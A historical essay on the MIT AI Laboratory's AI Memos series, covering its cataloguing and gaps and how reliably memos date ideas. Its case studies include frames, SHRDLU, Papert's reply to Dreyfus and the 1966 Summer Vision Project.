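# The MIT AI Laboratory's AI Memos as a historical record

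## What the AI Memos are and what they leave out

The AI Memos are a numbered series of informal papers from the artificial intelligence group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The series began in 1958, two years after the summer workshop that gave the field its name, and continued after the laboratory that issued it closed. It includes program descriptions, manuals, grant proposals, progress reports and many arguments. The memos are useful as a historical record because their authors mostly wrote before anyone could tell which of their ideas would work.

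John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky founded the group soon after both became assistant professors of mathematics at MIT. It started under MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics and, according to LFE Blog's *The Hidden Origins of Lisp* (2015), had one room, one secretary, two programmers, a key punch and six graduate students. McCarthy wanted logical foundations for reasoning and was designing the Lisp programming language. Minsky was more interested in heuristics, the rules of thumb that steer a program towards a solution. In 1963 MIT used money from ARPA, the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, to create Project MAC, a large computing project that housed the AI group. McCarthy moved to Stanford, and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had spent five years with the child psychologist Jean Piaget, came to run the group with Minsky. The group became a separate Artificial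 Intelligence Laboratory in 1970. On 1 July 2003 the laboratory merged with MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science to form CSAIL, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

### Memos, technical reports and working papers

The best account of the memos' purpose is Minsky's 1983 *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*. Minsky describes an AI Memo as "little more than half-baked schemes", written down for people inside and outside the laboratory to use. The author of a memo did not think the work finished or important enough to publish. Finished work, above all theses and final project reports, went into the technical reports or into journals. Working papers were for colleagues only, and their authors thought them too rough even for a memo. The informal papers could include program listings, circuit diagrams and charts showing where machinery was hidden under the laboratory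 floor. Minsky adds that they often contained substantial discoveries that nobody wrote up elsewhere.

In practice the laboratory used the label "AI Memo" more loosely than this. The MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's mail-order catalogue, *Bibliography* (1976), is itself AI Memo 191. It lists finished work as AI Memos, including Minsky's Turing Award lecture (AI Memo 187), a bachelor's thesis (204), a master's thesis (205) and a Cambridge doctoral thesis (211). The label is therefore weak evidence of how finished a paper was.

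The laboratory numbered its memos and technical reports in a single sequence. Numbers 219 to 236 are technical reports, so no memos are missing between AI Memo 218 and AI Memo 237. The numbers also do not always follow date order. AI Memo 218 dates from August 1971, but Technical Report 219 is a June 1964 report by Daniel Bobrow that had already appeared as Project MAC's first technical report. The laboratory apparently renumbered a batch of older Project MAC reports together. Many memos also had a Project MAC number, so AI Memo 111 and MAC-M-332 are the same paper.

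Seven entries in the 1976 catalogue are marked "never written", including Papert's "Paradoxical Perception" (AI Memo 124) and a piece by Minsky and Papert on learning and teaching (AI Memo 193). Their numbers were reserved for planned papers, so a citation to one of them refers to a paper that does not exist.

### How the papers survived

For the first two decades, a memo survived if someone kept a copy. In 1976, readers anywhere in the world could mail the order form at the back of the free catalogue to Mary Castro at 545 Technology Square, with payment in US currency. Most memos cost between $0.90 and $2.60, including postage. But the laboratory had already run out of most of the first 120 memos, including AI Memo 100, the 1966 memo on the Summer Vision Project. Readers could instead get government copies of some papers from the National Technical Information Service (NTIS). Later bibliographic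 records hosted by Virginia Tech show that this arrangement continued into the 1980s, when the AI Memo edition of Richard Stallman's manual for the text editor EMACS was "unavailable except as NTIS report".

The first attempt to collect all the memos was a microfiche edition published by Comtex in 1982. The University at Albany Libraries' catalogue entry, *Artificial Intelligence Memoranda of the AI Laboratory*, describes it as 455 fiches in chronological order, covering 1958 to 1979. A separate entry lists a 1986 continuation, which added memos 514 to 759 and technical reports on another 216 fiches.

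The free scans of the memos are in DSpace, MIT Libraries' online archive, and the surviving deposit dates suggest they were added in 2004. The collection *AI Memos (1959–2004)* has 1,217 records but fewer distinct works, because a revised memo can have its own record. For example, the manual for a program that simulated a PDP-11 computer appears twice, for December 1971 and February 1972. A companion collection of working papers from 1971 to 1995 has 291 items. In May 2026, DSpace had 1,835 items across all the laboratory's publications, and the remaining 327 are presumably the technical reports.

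### Which memo came first

The microfiche edition starts in 1958 and the DSpace collection in 1959; the earlier year is right. AI Memo 1, McCarthy's *An Algebraic Language for the Manipulation of Symbolic Expressions*, outlines the language that became Lisp. Its first page has no typed number or date, so the dating depends on catalogues, and the Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family* gives September 1958. That fits the catalogue date of October 1958 for AI Memo 3, McCarthy's *Symbol Manipulating Language*. It also fits McCarthy's *History of Lisp* (1979), which dates the start of Lisp's implementation to autumn 1958.

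The later year probably comes from a gap in MIT's own holdings. MIT CSAIL's *Artificial Intelligence Laboratory Series Complete Listing* omits AI Memos 1 to 5 and gives no date for 6 and 7. The earliest dated memo on the list is AI Memo 8, of 13 March 1959, so a date range built from the list would start in 1959. At least one of the missing memos, AI Memo 1, survives in private copies. One copy bears the stamp of Roland Silver, a co-author of AI Memo 36, with an address in Brookline, Massachusetts. The Computer History Museum obtained its scan from Tom Knight of CSAIL.

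The closing year is just as artificial. DSpace's historical collection covers documents published before 2005, but the CSAIL listing continues to AIM-2005-037 and includes papers from as late as December 2005. The AI Memo label was still in use more than two years after the merger.

The archive abbreviates "AI Memo" as "AIM", an abbreviation Stanford also used. After McCarthy moved there, Stanford's AI laboratory started its own series, and SAILDART's *Artificial Intelligence Memos* (1980) begins with an AIM-1 on predicate calculus, also by McCarthy. A bare reference to "McCarthy, AIM-1" could therefore mean either of two quite different papers.

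### What is missing

Minsky acknowledged that the collection was incomplete. He could not find a single copy of some memos and could not get permission to reprint others. He asked readers to send in any missing memos they had. These are simple gaps that can be filled if copies turn up later.

Work that nobody described at the time is harder to recover. Minsky's examples include eyeglasses with tiny cathode-ray tubes that projected solid images before the eyes, a small wireless terminal, and the interfaces for the first robotics experiments. The group's early computer graphics impressed visitors, but its members regarded them as "mere hacks" and did not photograph them. Minsky also spent three years building a personal computer and never documented it. Someone who counted memos to find out how the group spent its time would miss all of this. The memos probably favor work that a student or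 professor had some reason to write up over hardware and play.

Early results also went into other series. *Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and Rochester, 1959) describes four research projects and appeared in the quarterly progress report of the Research Laboratory of Electronics. AI Memo 12, on programs in Lisp, relies on that report's account of the language and is hard to follow without it.

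Minsky's biggest concern about gaps in the memos was that people seldom wrote down what they understood best, because they could explain it in a few moments. He wrote AI Memo 306, his widely read 1974 paper on representing knowledge, only after he met someone who disliked the idea. Until then, everyone had told him it was obvious. If he is right, the lack of a memo on an idea is poor evidence that nobody at the lab had it, and people may have discussed a subject well before anyone wrote a memo on it. No one can measure how often this happened, but it is a reason to treat the date of an idea's first mention in a memo as the latest date it could have arisen.

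Minsky's account also has weaknesses. He wrote it hastily, called his memory treacherous and asked readers not to regard his comments as history. The catalogues contradict him in at least two places. He says the results of the work on perceptrons (simple learning machines) came out "only in book form", but the 1976 catalogue lists AI Memo 140, *Perceptrons and Pattern Recognition* (September 1967), and AI Memo 167, on linear separation and learning (October 1968). Both are by Minsky and Papert, and both entries note that the material is in the book.

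The other case is Logo, the programming language at the centre of Papert's research on how children learn. This work had its own series, the Logo Memos, but most of those were also AI Memos. Minsky writes that the separate series is why the work "scarcely shows at all" in the AI Memos. Daily Papert's *MIT Logo Memo Archive* (2021) lists an AI Memo equivalent for 59 of the 61 Logo Memo numbers and marks the other two "unknown". Logo papers account for 23 of the 115 numbers, or a fifth, from AI Memo 246 (October 1971) to AI Memo 360 (May 1976).

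Minsky's remark does hold for the first years. Logo research began in the late 1960s, but Logo Memo 1 dates from October 1971. AI Memo 186 would have been a Logo report by Papert from around the start of 1970, but it is another of the seven memos that were never written.

### Reading a catalogue record

A DSpace record has an issue date, a deposit date and usually an abstract, but neither date is necessarily when the text was written. AI Memo 366, *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (Winston, 1976), has an issue date of 1 May 1976, but according to its abstract it gives the substance of a proposal submitted in June 1975. The scan was added to DSpace on 1 October 2004, and a Malaysian university library's copy of the record shows "Published: 2004". A historian who wants to know what the laboratory was promising, and when, needs the June 1975 date, which appears only in the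 abstract.

The day of the month in a memo's issue date is often a placeholder. AI Memo 200, a progress report, is dated 1 January 1970. According to its abstract, it mainly covers July 1968 to June 1969 but includes some work up to February 1970, so it must have been finished after the issue date. The date most likely records only the year.

The laboratory also issued old papers as new memos. The 1976 catalogue notes these cases:

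| AI Memo | Subject | First written or issued | Issued as a memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 | Self-replication (a term paper) | November 1967 | May 1970 |
| 205 | Look-ahead in one-person games | August 1968 | July 1970 |
| 211 | Equivalence problems in computation | 1967 | November 1970 |
| 253 | A computer-controlled eye tracker | September 1970 | February 1972 |
| 286 | Finding empty space for an object | August 1971 | March 1973 |

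Memos appeared one to three years after the discoveries they report, so their dates can put two discoveries in the wrong order. The memo numbers are no more reliable as a guide to order. McCarthy's "Programs with Common Sense", AI Memo 17, is numbered after memos dated March 1959, although the catalogue lists the paper as published in 1958.

Because some memos were revised, a familiar title may refer to a later version of the text. Carl Hewitt's memo on the programming language PLANNER came out in July 1967 as AI Memo 137. AI Memo 168 replaced it in October 1968. Hewitt revised Memo 168 in June 1969, and a technical report replaced it in April 1972. Anyone asking what Hewitt first expected of the language needs Memo 137, which the catalogue treats as obsolete.

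An AI Memo can duplicate another report. Minsky and Papert's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (AI Memo 252, 1972) carries a note that it is identical with pages 129 to 224 of Project MAC's progress report for July 1970 to July 1971. A claim that appears in both therefore has only one source, and the memo describes the work as it stood in mid-1971, although it is dated January 1972.

AI Memo 252 also shows why to read the scan rather than a transcription. One convenient web transcription includes headings such as "Core viewpoint" and "Document metadata & acknowledgments" that look like the work of a modern web editor, and someone could easily quote them as Minsky and Papert's words. It also lacks the figures. Minsky and Papert argue from an IQ-test puzzle whose answer is "figure 3", and from a five-year-old's drawing of a cube, which they think captures the cube's properties better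 than an adult's perspective drawing does. Readers cannot judge either argument without the drawings.

Catalogues also contain errors. AI Memo 30, from December 1961, describes the alpha-beta heuristic, a way for a game-playing program to skip moves that cannot affect its choice. The 1976 catalogue credits the memo to Tim Hart and Daniel Edwards, while the CSAIL listing credits Hart and a "D.J. Richards". A reader can settle the question by checking the memo's title page. Page images are also more reliable than the searchable text behind them, because the software that produces the text sometimes misreads words. In one copy of the 1976 catalogue, the searchable text gives the title of AI Memo 100 as "Summer Vlelon Project", so a search for "vision" misses it.

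## Research claims: what a memo can prove

People cite AI Memos as evidence that someone had an idea by a certain date, that a program worked, or that an opponent was wrong. A memo is good evidence of the date and weaker evidence that the program worked. It is poor evidence that an opponent was wrong, because its author is a party to the dispute.

### That an idea existed by a certain date

If a memo describes an idea and its date is reliable, the idea existed by then. The memo alone can't show that the idea was new, so a historian also needs earlier papers from the laboratory and some knowledge of what people were writing elsewhere.

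AI Memo 306, "A Framework for Representing Knowledge" (June 1974), is Minsky's paper on frames, which are data structures for stereotyped situations. One of his examples is a child's birthday party. The top of the frame would hold whatever is true of every party, such as that some child has a birthday. Below that would be slots for the host, guests, present and food. A slot can set conditions on what fills it, and it normally starts with a default, perhaps a cake for the food. A program that read about a girl taking a kite to a party could treat the kite as a present, and drop that assumption if the story contradicted it.

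Winston printed Minsky's paper on frames in his 1975 collection *The Psychology of Computer Vision*, and shorter versions followed in later anthologies. Any of these versions explains what a frame is, but the memo is safer evidence of what Minsky thought in 1974 because it is the earliest text and is uncut. For Minsky's AI Memos 33 and 52, mathematical papers on very simple universal computers, the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's catalogue refers readers to "a better version" in his 1967 book *Computation*. Historians can still use those memos to date the work, and turn to the book for the proof.

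Sources differ even on when Minsky proposed frames. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, quotes Minsky's definition and dates it to 1973. That may be a slip or reflect an earlier draft. Either way, it fits Minsky's recollection that the idea was familiar before he wrote the memo.

AI Memo 252, which describes work up to mid-1971, supports this recollection. Minsky and Papert ask there why people see the same shape as a square in one row of figures and as a diamond in another. They suggest that the viewer takes an axis from the direction of the row. This choice is "by default only", so the viewer can easily override it. The idea is much like a frame's default, and it came three years before AI Memo 306.

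The idea also has older parallels outside computing. Dreyfus and Dreyfus find a close match in the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, who held that our idea of an object combines fixed features with expectations that experience can revise. They do not claim that Minsky borrowed from Husserl, but anyone who cites AI Memo 306 as the origin of the idea, and not just of its use in AI, has to account for the resemblance.

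Historians of programming languages, including Herbert Stoyan, have used the early Lisp memos to work out when McCarthy added each part of the language. AI Memo 8, from March 1959, has the same title as the paper that made Lisp widely known in 1960, so historians can date that work about a year earlier. The laboratory's 1971 catalogue gives them little help, since it covers AI Memos 1 to 7 and 9 to 14 only with notes that they concern early Lisp development.

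Historians can use the memos on Scheme, a small dialect of Lisp, to study motives as well as dates. Gerald Sussman and Guy Steele introduced the language in AI Memo 349 (December 1975). They explain there that Carl Hewitt's work on "actors", a model of computation based on passing messages, inspired their interpreter, a detail that a later language manual could easily have left out.

### That a program worked

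A description of a program shows what its author meant it to do, and a transcript shows that the program gave certain answers at least once. Showing that the program worked more generally requires inputs that somebody else chose, a record of the failures and, ideally, the code.

Without such records, stories about programs can change greatly as they are retold. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, traces one that began at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Minsky had proposed rules for a program to prove geometry theorems. Before anyone had written the program, people tried the rules by hand on the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The elegant proof they got compares a triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with its mirror image, ACB. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and angle B equals angle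 C.

In later versions of the story, a computer invented this proof. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby eventually credited it to a real program by Herbert Gelernter, although Papert found no mention of the proof in Gelernter's papers.

SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's language program, certainly ran. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes it. This paper, Technical Report 235, is a revised version of the dissertation he submitted in August 1970. A user typed English sentences about a table, a box, and some blocks and pyramids. The program answered questions and moved the objects with a simulated hand on a screen, with no physical robot. This simplified setting was called the blocks world.

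Project MAC's printing of AI Memo 252 explains how the program carried out a command, planning every step before the hand moved. Suppose the hand is holding block B2 and the user asks for block B1. Because the hand is full, the grasping procedure sets a smaller goal of getting rid of B2. That goal calls a procedure for putting one thing on another, which looks for a free space on the table and works out where the hand must go. The program then clears anything on top of B1, which may mean running the grasping procedure again for each obstacle. If a step fails, Hewitt's language PLANNER returns to the last choice and tries another option.

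The program also stored its larger goals, with a start time, an end time and a reason for each. In the sample dialogue, the user asks why it picked up a pyramid and then keeps asking why. Its answers move up the chain of goals, from getting rid of the pyramid to clearing a cube to building a stack, and end with "because you asked me to". The program attached that reason to any goal that came from the user, so the answer is not evidence of insight. In another exchange, the user defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program builds one. It could not determine whether one pyramid could support another, and when told to stack two of them, it tried and failed.

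In AI Memo 252, Minsky and Papert called the system "radically more ambitious" than earlier work on language, but told readers to take the dialogue "with some skepticism". They explained that the vocabulary was thin and that the conversation worked because the user stayed close to what the program could handle. Papert had supervised Winograd's thesis, so their assessment was not independent, but that makes the warning more believable.

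The warning is easy to miss. The preface to the Project MAC volume calls the recent AI work "an enormous conceptual advance", and the abstract of Winograd's report refers to "normal English dialog" without the warning. Two convenient web texts of AI Memo 252, *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971), also omit it. The version that Minsky later corrected for the web stops before the SHRDLU pages and refers readers to the thesis, while the transcription without figures reduces those pages to a summary. A historian who used only these texts could wrongly conclude that the laboratory had oversold the program.

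Winograd later confirmed that the warning was justified. He recalled working through the dialogue line by line. He thought a question similar to one in the dialogue would probably get an answer, but he never tried to make a program he could hand to a stranger, and nobody pressed him to. People wanted something he could demonstrate. The transcript is therefore good evidence that SHRDLU could do what it shows, but we can't infer much from it about how the program would cope with anyone else's English.

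Winograd also came to doubt the approach. By 1988, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, he had "lost faith" in AI and was teaching Martin Heidegger's philosophy to computer science students at Stanford. He worried that nobody could formalize the common sense people use to judge which facts and goals matter in a situation.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus went further, arguing that small artificial worlds could never be combined into the everyday one. Business and theatre, for example, make sense only against a background of shared human concerns, which a world of blocks lacks. Minsky and Papert had already admitted that such a "micro-world" was "a fairyland", and that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world, but they hoped to join many of them together. Both sides therefore agreed that SHRDLU's world was artificial. They disagreed about whether it was a step towards anything larger,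 which no record of the program's performance could have settled.

The evidence for Richard Greenblatt's chess program, MacHack, is better. Minsky and Papert wrote in AI Memo 252 that it played "fairly good chess, by amateur tournament standards". Its opponents, who included Hubert Dreyfus, had every reason to look for its weaknesses, and other people can check the record of a chess game.

### That an opponent was wrong

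A memo that attacks someone needs the most support from other sources. A reader has to check the opponent's words in context and find out what happened later. It also helps to judge the opponent's conclusion separately from the reasons for it, since either can be wrong without the other.

Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT when he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He argued that AI research repeatedly succeeded early and then stagnated, and that this would continue because human thought depends on abilities that no one can program into a digital computer. Papert published a furious reply in January 1968 as AI Memo 154, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies".

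The memo is also unfinished. It is marked "DRAFT — not for distribution", and three promised appendices, including one on chess, had yet to be added. The laboratory's 1971 catalogue nevertheless lists it as available. The DSpace abstract is no guide to the memo's contents because it repeats Papert's opening paragraph, which ends with the question of whether a robot arm could play ping-pong. Papert explains later in the memo that he had started the ping-pong story himself, as a joke.

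Dreyfus thought that digital computers could manage checkers but not chess, which has too many possible continuations for a machine to search them all. A machine that ignored some might miss the one that mattered, whereas a person can "zero in" on a promising part of the board. Dreyfus concluded that the limit of what researchers could program was "near", and wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

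Papert arranged a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, which Dreyfus lost. The newsletter SIGART printed the game with Dreyfus's statement about chess programs as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. This was a reasonable defence of the statement, since Papert himself thought that MacHack might be the first chess program with few enough bugs to show what it could do. It was a much weaker defence of Dreyfus's wider theory, in which he did claim that significant progress would need a different kind of computer.

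Papert also had a better argument against Dreyfus than the game. He argued that if MacHack counted as significant progress, Dreyfus had put the limit on what computers could do in the wrong place. If it did not count because it was not a world champion, then the limit was above the level of most human players, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary people were not deluding themselves.

One of Papert's objections needs no outside evidence. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". Papert assumed a modest five legal moves at each turn, which gives 5^20, or about 95 trillion, sequences. A computer that examined one sequence every microsecond would need about three years to choose a move. Papert allowed that Dreyfus might have meant "twenty or fewer", but then the remark would not distinguish checkers from chess.

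Later events favored Papert. In 1997 a digital computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer on Papert's side, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, and he was wrong by about thirty years. Dreyfus could still say that the machines did not play as people do, but Papert had already pointed out that the dispute was about whether a program could do the job, by whatever method.

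Dreyfus's other argument concerned ambiguity. The meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are just as unsettled. It seemed to follow that a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle any of them. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem because they can leave an ambiguity unresolved until it matters, and that a digital computer "by definition" could not do so.

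Papert replied with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown's value depends on the other's, but anyone can work out that x is 100 and y is 1. Programmers also often define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of n, for instance, is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the definition stops at zero. Papert accused Dreyfus of the "Unthinkable Fallacy," calling a procedure impossible merely because one cannot think how to carry it out.

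This refutes the claim that the circle is vicious, but it does not explain how to make a computer understand English. Papert conceded that ambiguity was a serious practical problem. Daniel Bobrow's program, one of those he cited, avoided ambiguity by treating every story it read as an algebra problem.

Readers need to check both Papert's and Dreyfus's quotations against the original texts to judge whether either man quoted fairly. Papert complained that Dreyfus had quoted Norbert Wiener's praise of chess machines without the next sentence, in which Wiener says that they sometimes "commit absurdities". But Papert also left gaps when he quoted Dreyfus on ambiguity, noting that the dots "represent long passages".

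Dreyfus did not think anyone had answered him. In 1988 he and his brother quoted Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who had written that the replies to Dreyfus had "simply not engaged" his central point about context. The brothers argued that common sense might not be a body of facts. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may just learn how typical cases behave, without any theory of them. They thought the attempt to write common sense down had blocked theoretical AI for a decade, and that neural networks, which learn from examples, were worth trying again.

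In the 1960s Dreyfus said that digital computers could not behave intelligently. By 1988 he was objecting instead to programs built from explicit symbols and rules, and was hopeful about networks that researchers could simulate on a digital computer. The later position has held up much better. Digital computers now routinely translate languages and recognize faces, so the original claim was false. But they do it after training on large amounts of data, which is closer to what the Dreyfus brothers hoped for than to the programs Papert defended.

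Papert had classed people who expected intelligence to emerge from "self-organizing" machines as extremists, along with Dreyfus. But he had also asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where those of the 1960s had failed, a good question that Dreyfus had not considered. AI Memo 154 was right that Dreyfus had not proved anything impossible, but it was mostly wrong about which methods would work.

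In November 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books. Williams agreed that understanding even simple remarks takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. But he thought Dreyfus had exaggerated in claiming to prove the limits of computers, and had demanded that machines always be as intelligent as people sometimes are. Papert had made the same complaint.

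Williams also used Papert's checkers calculation, with the same five moves, depth of twenty and comparison with the number of microseconds in a year, but he did not mention Papert. He may have seen the memo, in which case the draft had travelled some way, or the example may have been a common one.

The dispute has recently come back. In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Stager and Martinez report that skeptics are sharing the story of Dreyfus as a prophet whom his colleagues shunned. Both admire Papert, and they answer with AI Memo 154's distinction between "Turing Barriers", which no computer can ever cross, and "Theory Barriers", which reflect only what people do not yet know. They argue that Dreyfus kept mistaking Theory Barriers for Turing Barriers.

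They are right about chess, translation and faces. They also grant that Dreyfus was right about how hard it is to turn tacit knowledge into rules. They leave out the other two barriers on Papert's list, money and people. Papert thought these were the main obstacles to building even a mildly intelligent robot in 1968.

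## Plans: the Summer Vision Project memo of 1966

A plan describes what people will attempt, whereas a forecast is a claim that they will succeed, usually by some date. A plan can fall short and still have been sensible, because people often start work they may not finish, and a supervisor may set a hard target mainly to keep a team working toward the same goal. Plans are therefore weaker evidence than forecasts of what people expected, but they are still some evidence, since few people would schedule for August a job that they thought would take decades.

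AI Memo 100, which sets out the Summer Vision Project, is a plan that became famous as a forecast.

### The popular story

The popular story is that Minsky thought computer vision was so easy that he gave it to a student as a summer job. In *Tasks*, an xkcd web comic, he assigns "a couple of undergrads" to program a computer to identify the objects in a scene and expects them to finish by the end of the summer.

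The story also appears in serious histories. Szeliski's standard textbook, *Computer Vision* (2022), quotes it from Margaret Boden's 2006 history of cognitive science. In Boden's version, Minsky asked Gerald Sussman to "spend the summer linking a camera to a computer" and get the computer to describe what it saw. Szeliski notes that Boden cites as the original source Daniel Crevier's history of AI, published in 1993, 27 years after the event. He tells the story in his main text but corrects it in a footnote, which says that Papert wrote the memo and a cohort of students took part.

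The task has grown in later retellings. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey of research on object detection, says that Minsky set out to solve visual perception in one summer, and presents this as a possible starting point of the field. A recent course page, *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, lists the project under Minsky's name as a failed prediction about "the fundamental problems of object recognition". The page quotes Minsky in its other entry for him, from 1967, but not in this one. AI Memo 100 could not supply a quotation, because Papert, not Minsky, wrote it, and he did not predict there that the project would succeed.

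### What Papert planned

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), dated 7 July, opens with Papert's aim of using "our summer workers effectively" to build "a significant part of a visual system". He chose this task partly because he could divide it into parts that people could work on separately. Sussman, who later helped create Scheme, coordinated the meetings, and Papert assigned parts of the program to him and ten others. They included Richard Greenblatt, who began his chess program that November, and Adolfo Guzman, who later wrote one of the laboratory's most successful vision programs.

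The goal for July was to analyze scenes containing balls, bricks and cylinders. The objects would not overlap, each face would have a uniform color or texture, and the background would be plain. In August, the group would try similar objects with more complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing and colored bands, or a cylindrical battery, and then move on to "tools, cups, etc." The August goals were more tentative than July's, because Papert fixed the structure of the work only for the first phase, which would end sometime in July, and invited everyone to discuss the second.

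Papert also set general goals for the program, which would divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions, and then name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. The DSpace abstract of *The Summer Vision Project* reproduces this passage but stops just before the balls and bricks. Anyone who reads only the abstract sees the most ambitious sentence in the memo without the limits that follow it, which may have helped the popular story spread.

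### How the program would have worked

By 1963, Lawrence Roberts, an MIT doctoral student, had written a vision program that looked for abrupt changes of brightness in a photograph, joined them into a line drawing and matched the drawing with stored solid shapes (Nilsson 2010). Papert wanted to start from surfaces instead of lines, and considered this an original feature of his design.

If the camera were pointed at a cylinder on a plain table, the program would first measure the brightness of each point through three color filters. The ratios of these readings would give the color, and other functions would measure texture. A separate program, assigned to someone named Simpson, would choose the measurements that suited the scene.

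Sussman's program would then look for connected regions whose surface properties stayed roughly constant, such as the top of the cylinder. Leslie Lamport, later known for his work on distributed computing, was responsible for a program that would record which parts of the picture had been examined and call Sussman's program again as needed. Each region would have a list of properties, including its size, surface quality, boundary points and neighboring regions.

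Next, the program would scan the rectangle around each region more finely and trace the region's outer edge. Other programs would cut that edge into segments and classify them. In Papert's example, a cylinder, the edge of the end face is a single smooth, convex curve. The edge of the side has four segments: a straight line, a convex curve, another straight line and a concave curve, with opposite segments parallel.

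The system would identify objects using rules, each with a pattern and an action. If a region's properties matched the pattern, the action could change the property list or call any other function in the system. The description of the cylinder could serve as a pattern, so regions that fitted it would be identified as a cylinder. Papert assigned object identification to Guzman, Sussman and W. H. Henneman, but described it in much less detail than the work on regions and edges.

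### Minsky's defence

Matthew Turk (2016) recalled hearing Minsky dispute the popular story in a class. His email, *50 years of computer vision*, replied to a colleague at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had just circulated the story for the project's fiftieth anniversary. According to Turk, Minsky said that the group was "not so naïve" and that the memo described one specific early project, whose goal was neither computer vision as a whole nor object recognition in general. Minsky also said that Sussman was given the job to bring in fresh eyes and "shake things up a bit".

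This is a second-hand recollection of a man defending his own group, so it needs support, and the memo provides some. Papert wrote "a significant part of a visual system", and nobody who thought vision was one easy problem would have started with plain bricks on a plain background. The group also had some grounds for confidence. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) recall that it had developed tower-building programs in 1965 and 1966 that could see real blocks if the blocks were clearly lit and did not hide one another. The group had therefore nearly solved the problem of seeing bricks before the summer began, and the July plan mainly added balls and cylinders.

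The popular story has some basis. Sussman, an undergraduate, did coordinate the project, and Papert listed him on four of the ten parts of the program, more than anyone else. Neither Papert nor Turk says who chose him, so it may well have been Minsky.

The defence is much less convincing for the August goals. A program that could pick out tools and cups against complicated backgrounds and name them would have been close to general object recognition. Papert may not have expected to get that far, but he thought it worth including in a two-month schedule.

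### What the group had by 1970

The first written result was AI Memo 111, the 25-page *Summer Vision Programs* of October 1966 (Lamport, 1966). According to its abstract, Lamport assumed that a square array of numbers describing the scene was already in the computer. His programs therefore belonged to the middle of Papert's design, after the camera stage. The memo is evidence that at least one person finished and documented a piece of the system. In a later note on it, Lamport wrote that he had no memory of the document, which seemed to describe the Lisp programs he wrote that summer. He called it "of no technical interest" except as proof that he was already writing precise documentation. He did not mention whether the pieces of the system ever worked together.

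The laboratory made visible progress with blocks. MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* (1968) reported that the laboratory had combined a computer, a television camera and a mechanical arm into a system that could find blocks on a table, judge their sizes, and stack them into a tower or sort them into piles.

AI Memo 200, *1968–1969 Progress Report*, is much less optimistic about vision in general. In it, Minsky and Papert (1969) wrote that, with very few exceptions, past attempts at computer analysis of scenes had been "rather fruitless". They blamed the fixed sequence of stages that almost everyone had used: clean up the picture, sharpen its features, extract edges and corners, group these into objects, and identify the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes on to the next, and the final result was chaos.

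They illustrated the problem with an easy scene of three dull white cubes against a dark background, with none of the writing found on Papert's cigarette pack. Arnold Griffith had measured the brightness along horizontal lines across the picture. An outer edge gave a clear signal, but so did a shadow on the background. The picture also contained a reflection of one cube in another, a crack between two cubes and a spot of dirt on a corner. The inner edges, which the program most needed, often gave only weak signals. A program that looked at one small patch at a time could not tell which of these were edges of objects.

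Minsky and Papert did not mention the Summer Vision Project in this passage, but the criticism partly applies to it. Papert's plan also went from measurements to regions, then to edges, then to objects. It was more flexible than the sequence he later attacked, because Lamport's program could call the region-finder again for more information and the rules could call any part of the system. By 1970, he and Minsky wanted much more flexibility. In what they called a "vertical" system, the program would use a guess about an object to help choose where to look for its edges. If a corner suggested a missing line, for instance, the program could check for it in that one place, which took far less computation than searching the whole picture for faint lines.

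AI Memo 200 also describes what worked. By early 1970, the group had a complete chain of programs that went from a picture to recognizing wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks. Guzman's program SEE, in the middle of the chain, decided which faces belonged to the same object by looking at the points where lines met. A Y-shaped junction was evidence that all three faces around it belonged together, and an arrow-shaped one linked two faces. A T-shaped junction usually meant that one object was partly hiding another, so SEE made no link there. At the end of the chain, Patrick Winston's program could learn what an arch was from a few examples and near misses.

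However, Guzman's work on SEE had avoided the hardest part of the problem, which was finding the edges of objects. According to Nilsson, Guzman first ran the program on perfect line drawings. He later used photographs of wooden blocks, but he had painted the blocks black and their edges white. In AI Memo 200, Minsky and Papert admitted that finding the edges was "still a problem".

### The July and August goals seven years later

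The clearest evidence of how far the group fell short comes from the 1973 proposal, where Minsky and Papert wrote that until then the laboratory's main vision system "could deal only with polyhedral objects having uniform plane surfaces". A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a block, wedge or pyramid.

By that standard, the group had met only part of the July goal. In 1973 its main system could handle bricks but not balls or cylinders, which Papert had scheduled for the first month seven years earlier. The comparison is slightly unfair, because by then the system could handle objects that partly hid one another, which Papert had left out of the July scenes. A simpler program might have handled a lone ball on a plain table in 1966 without anyone writing it up, but AI Memo 200 does not mention one.

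The main system could not have met any of the August goals. The battery and the cups have curved surfaces. The cigarette pack has flat faces, but the writing on them makes them non-uniform.

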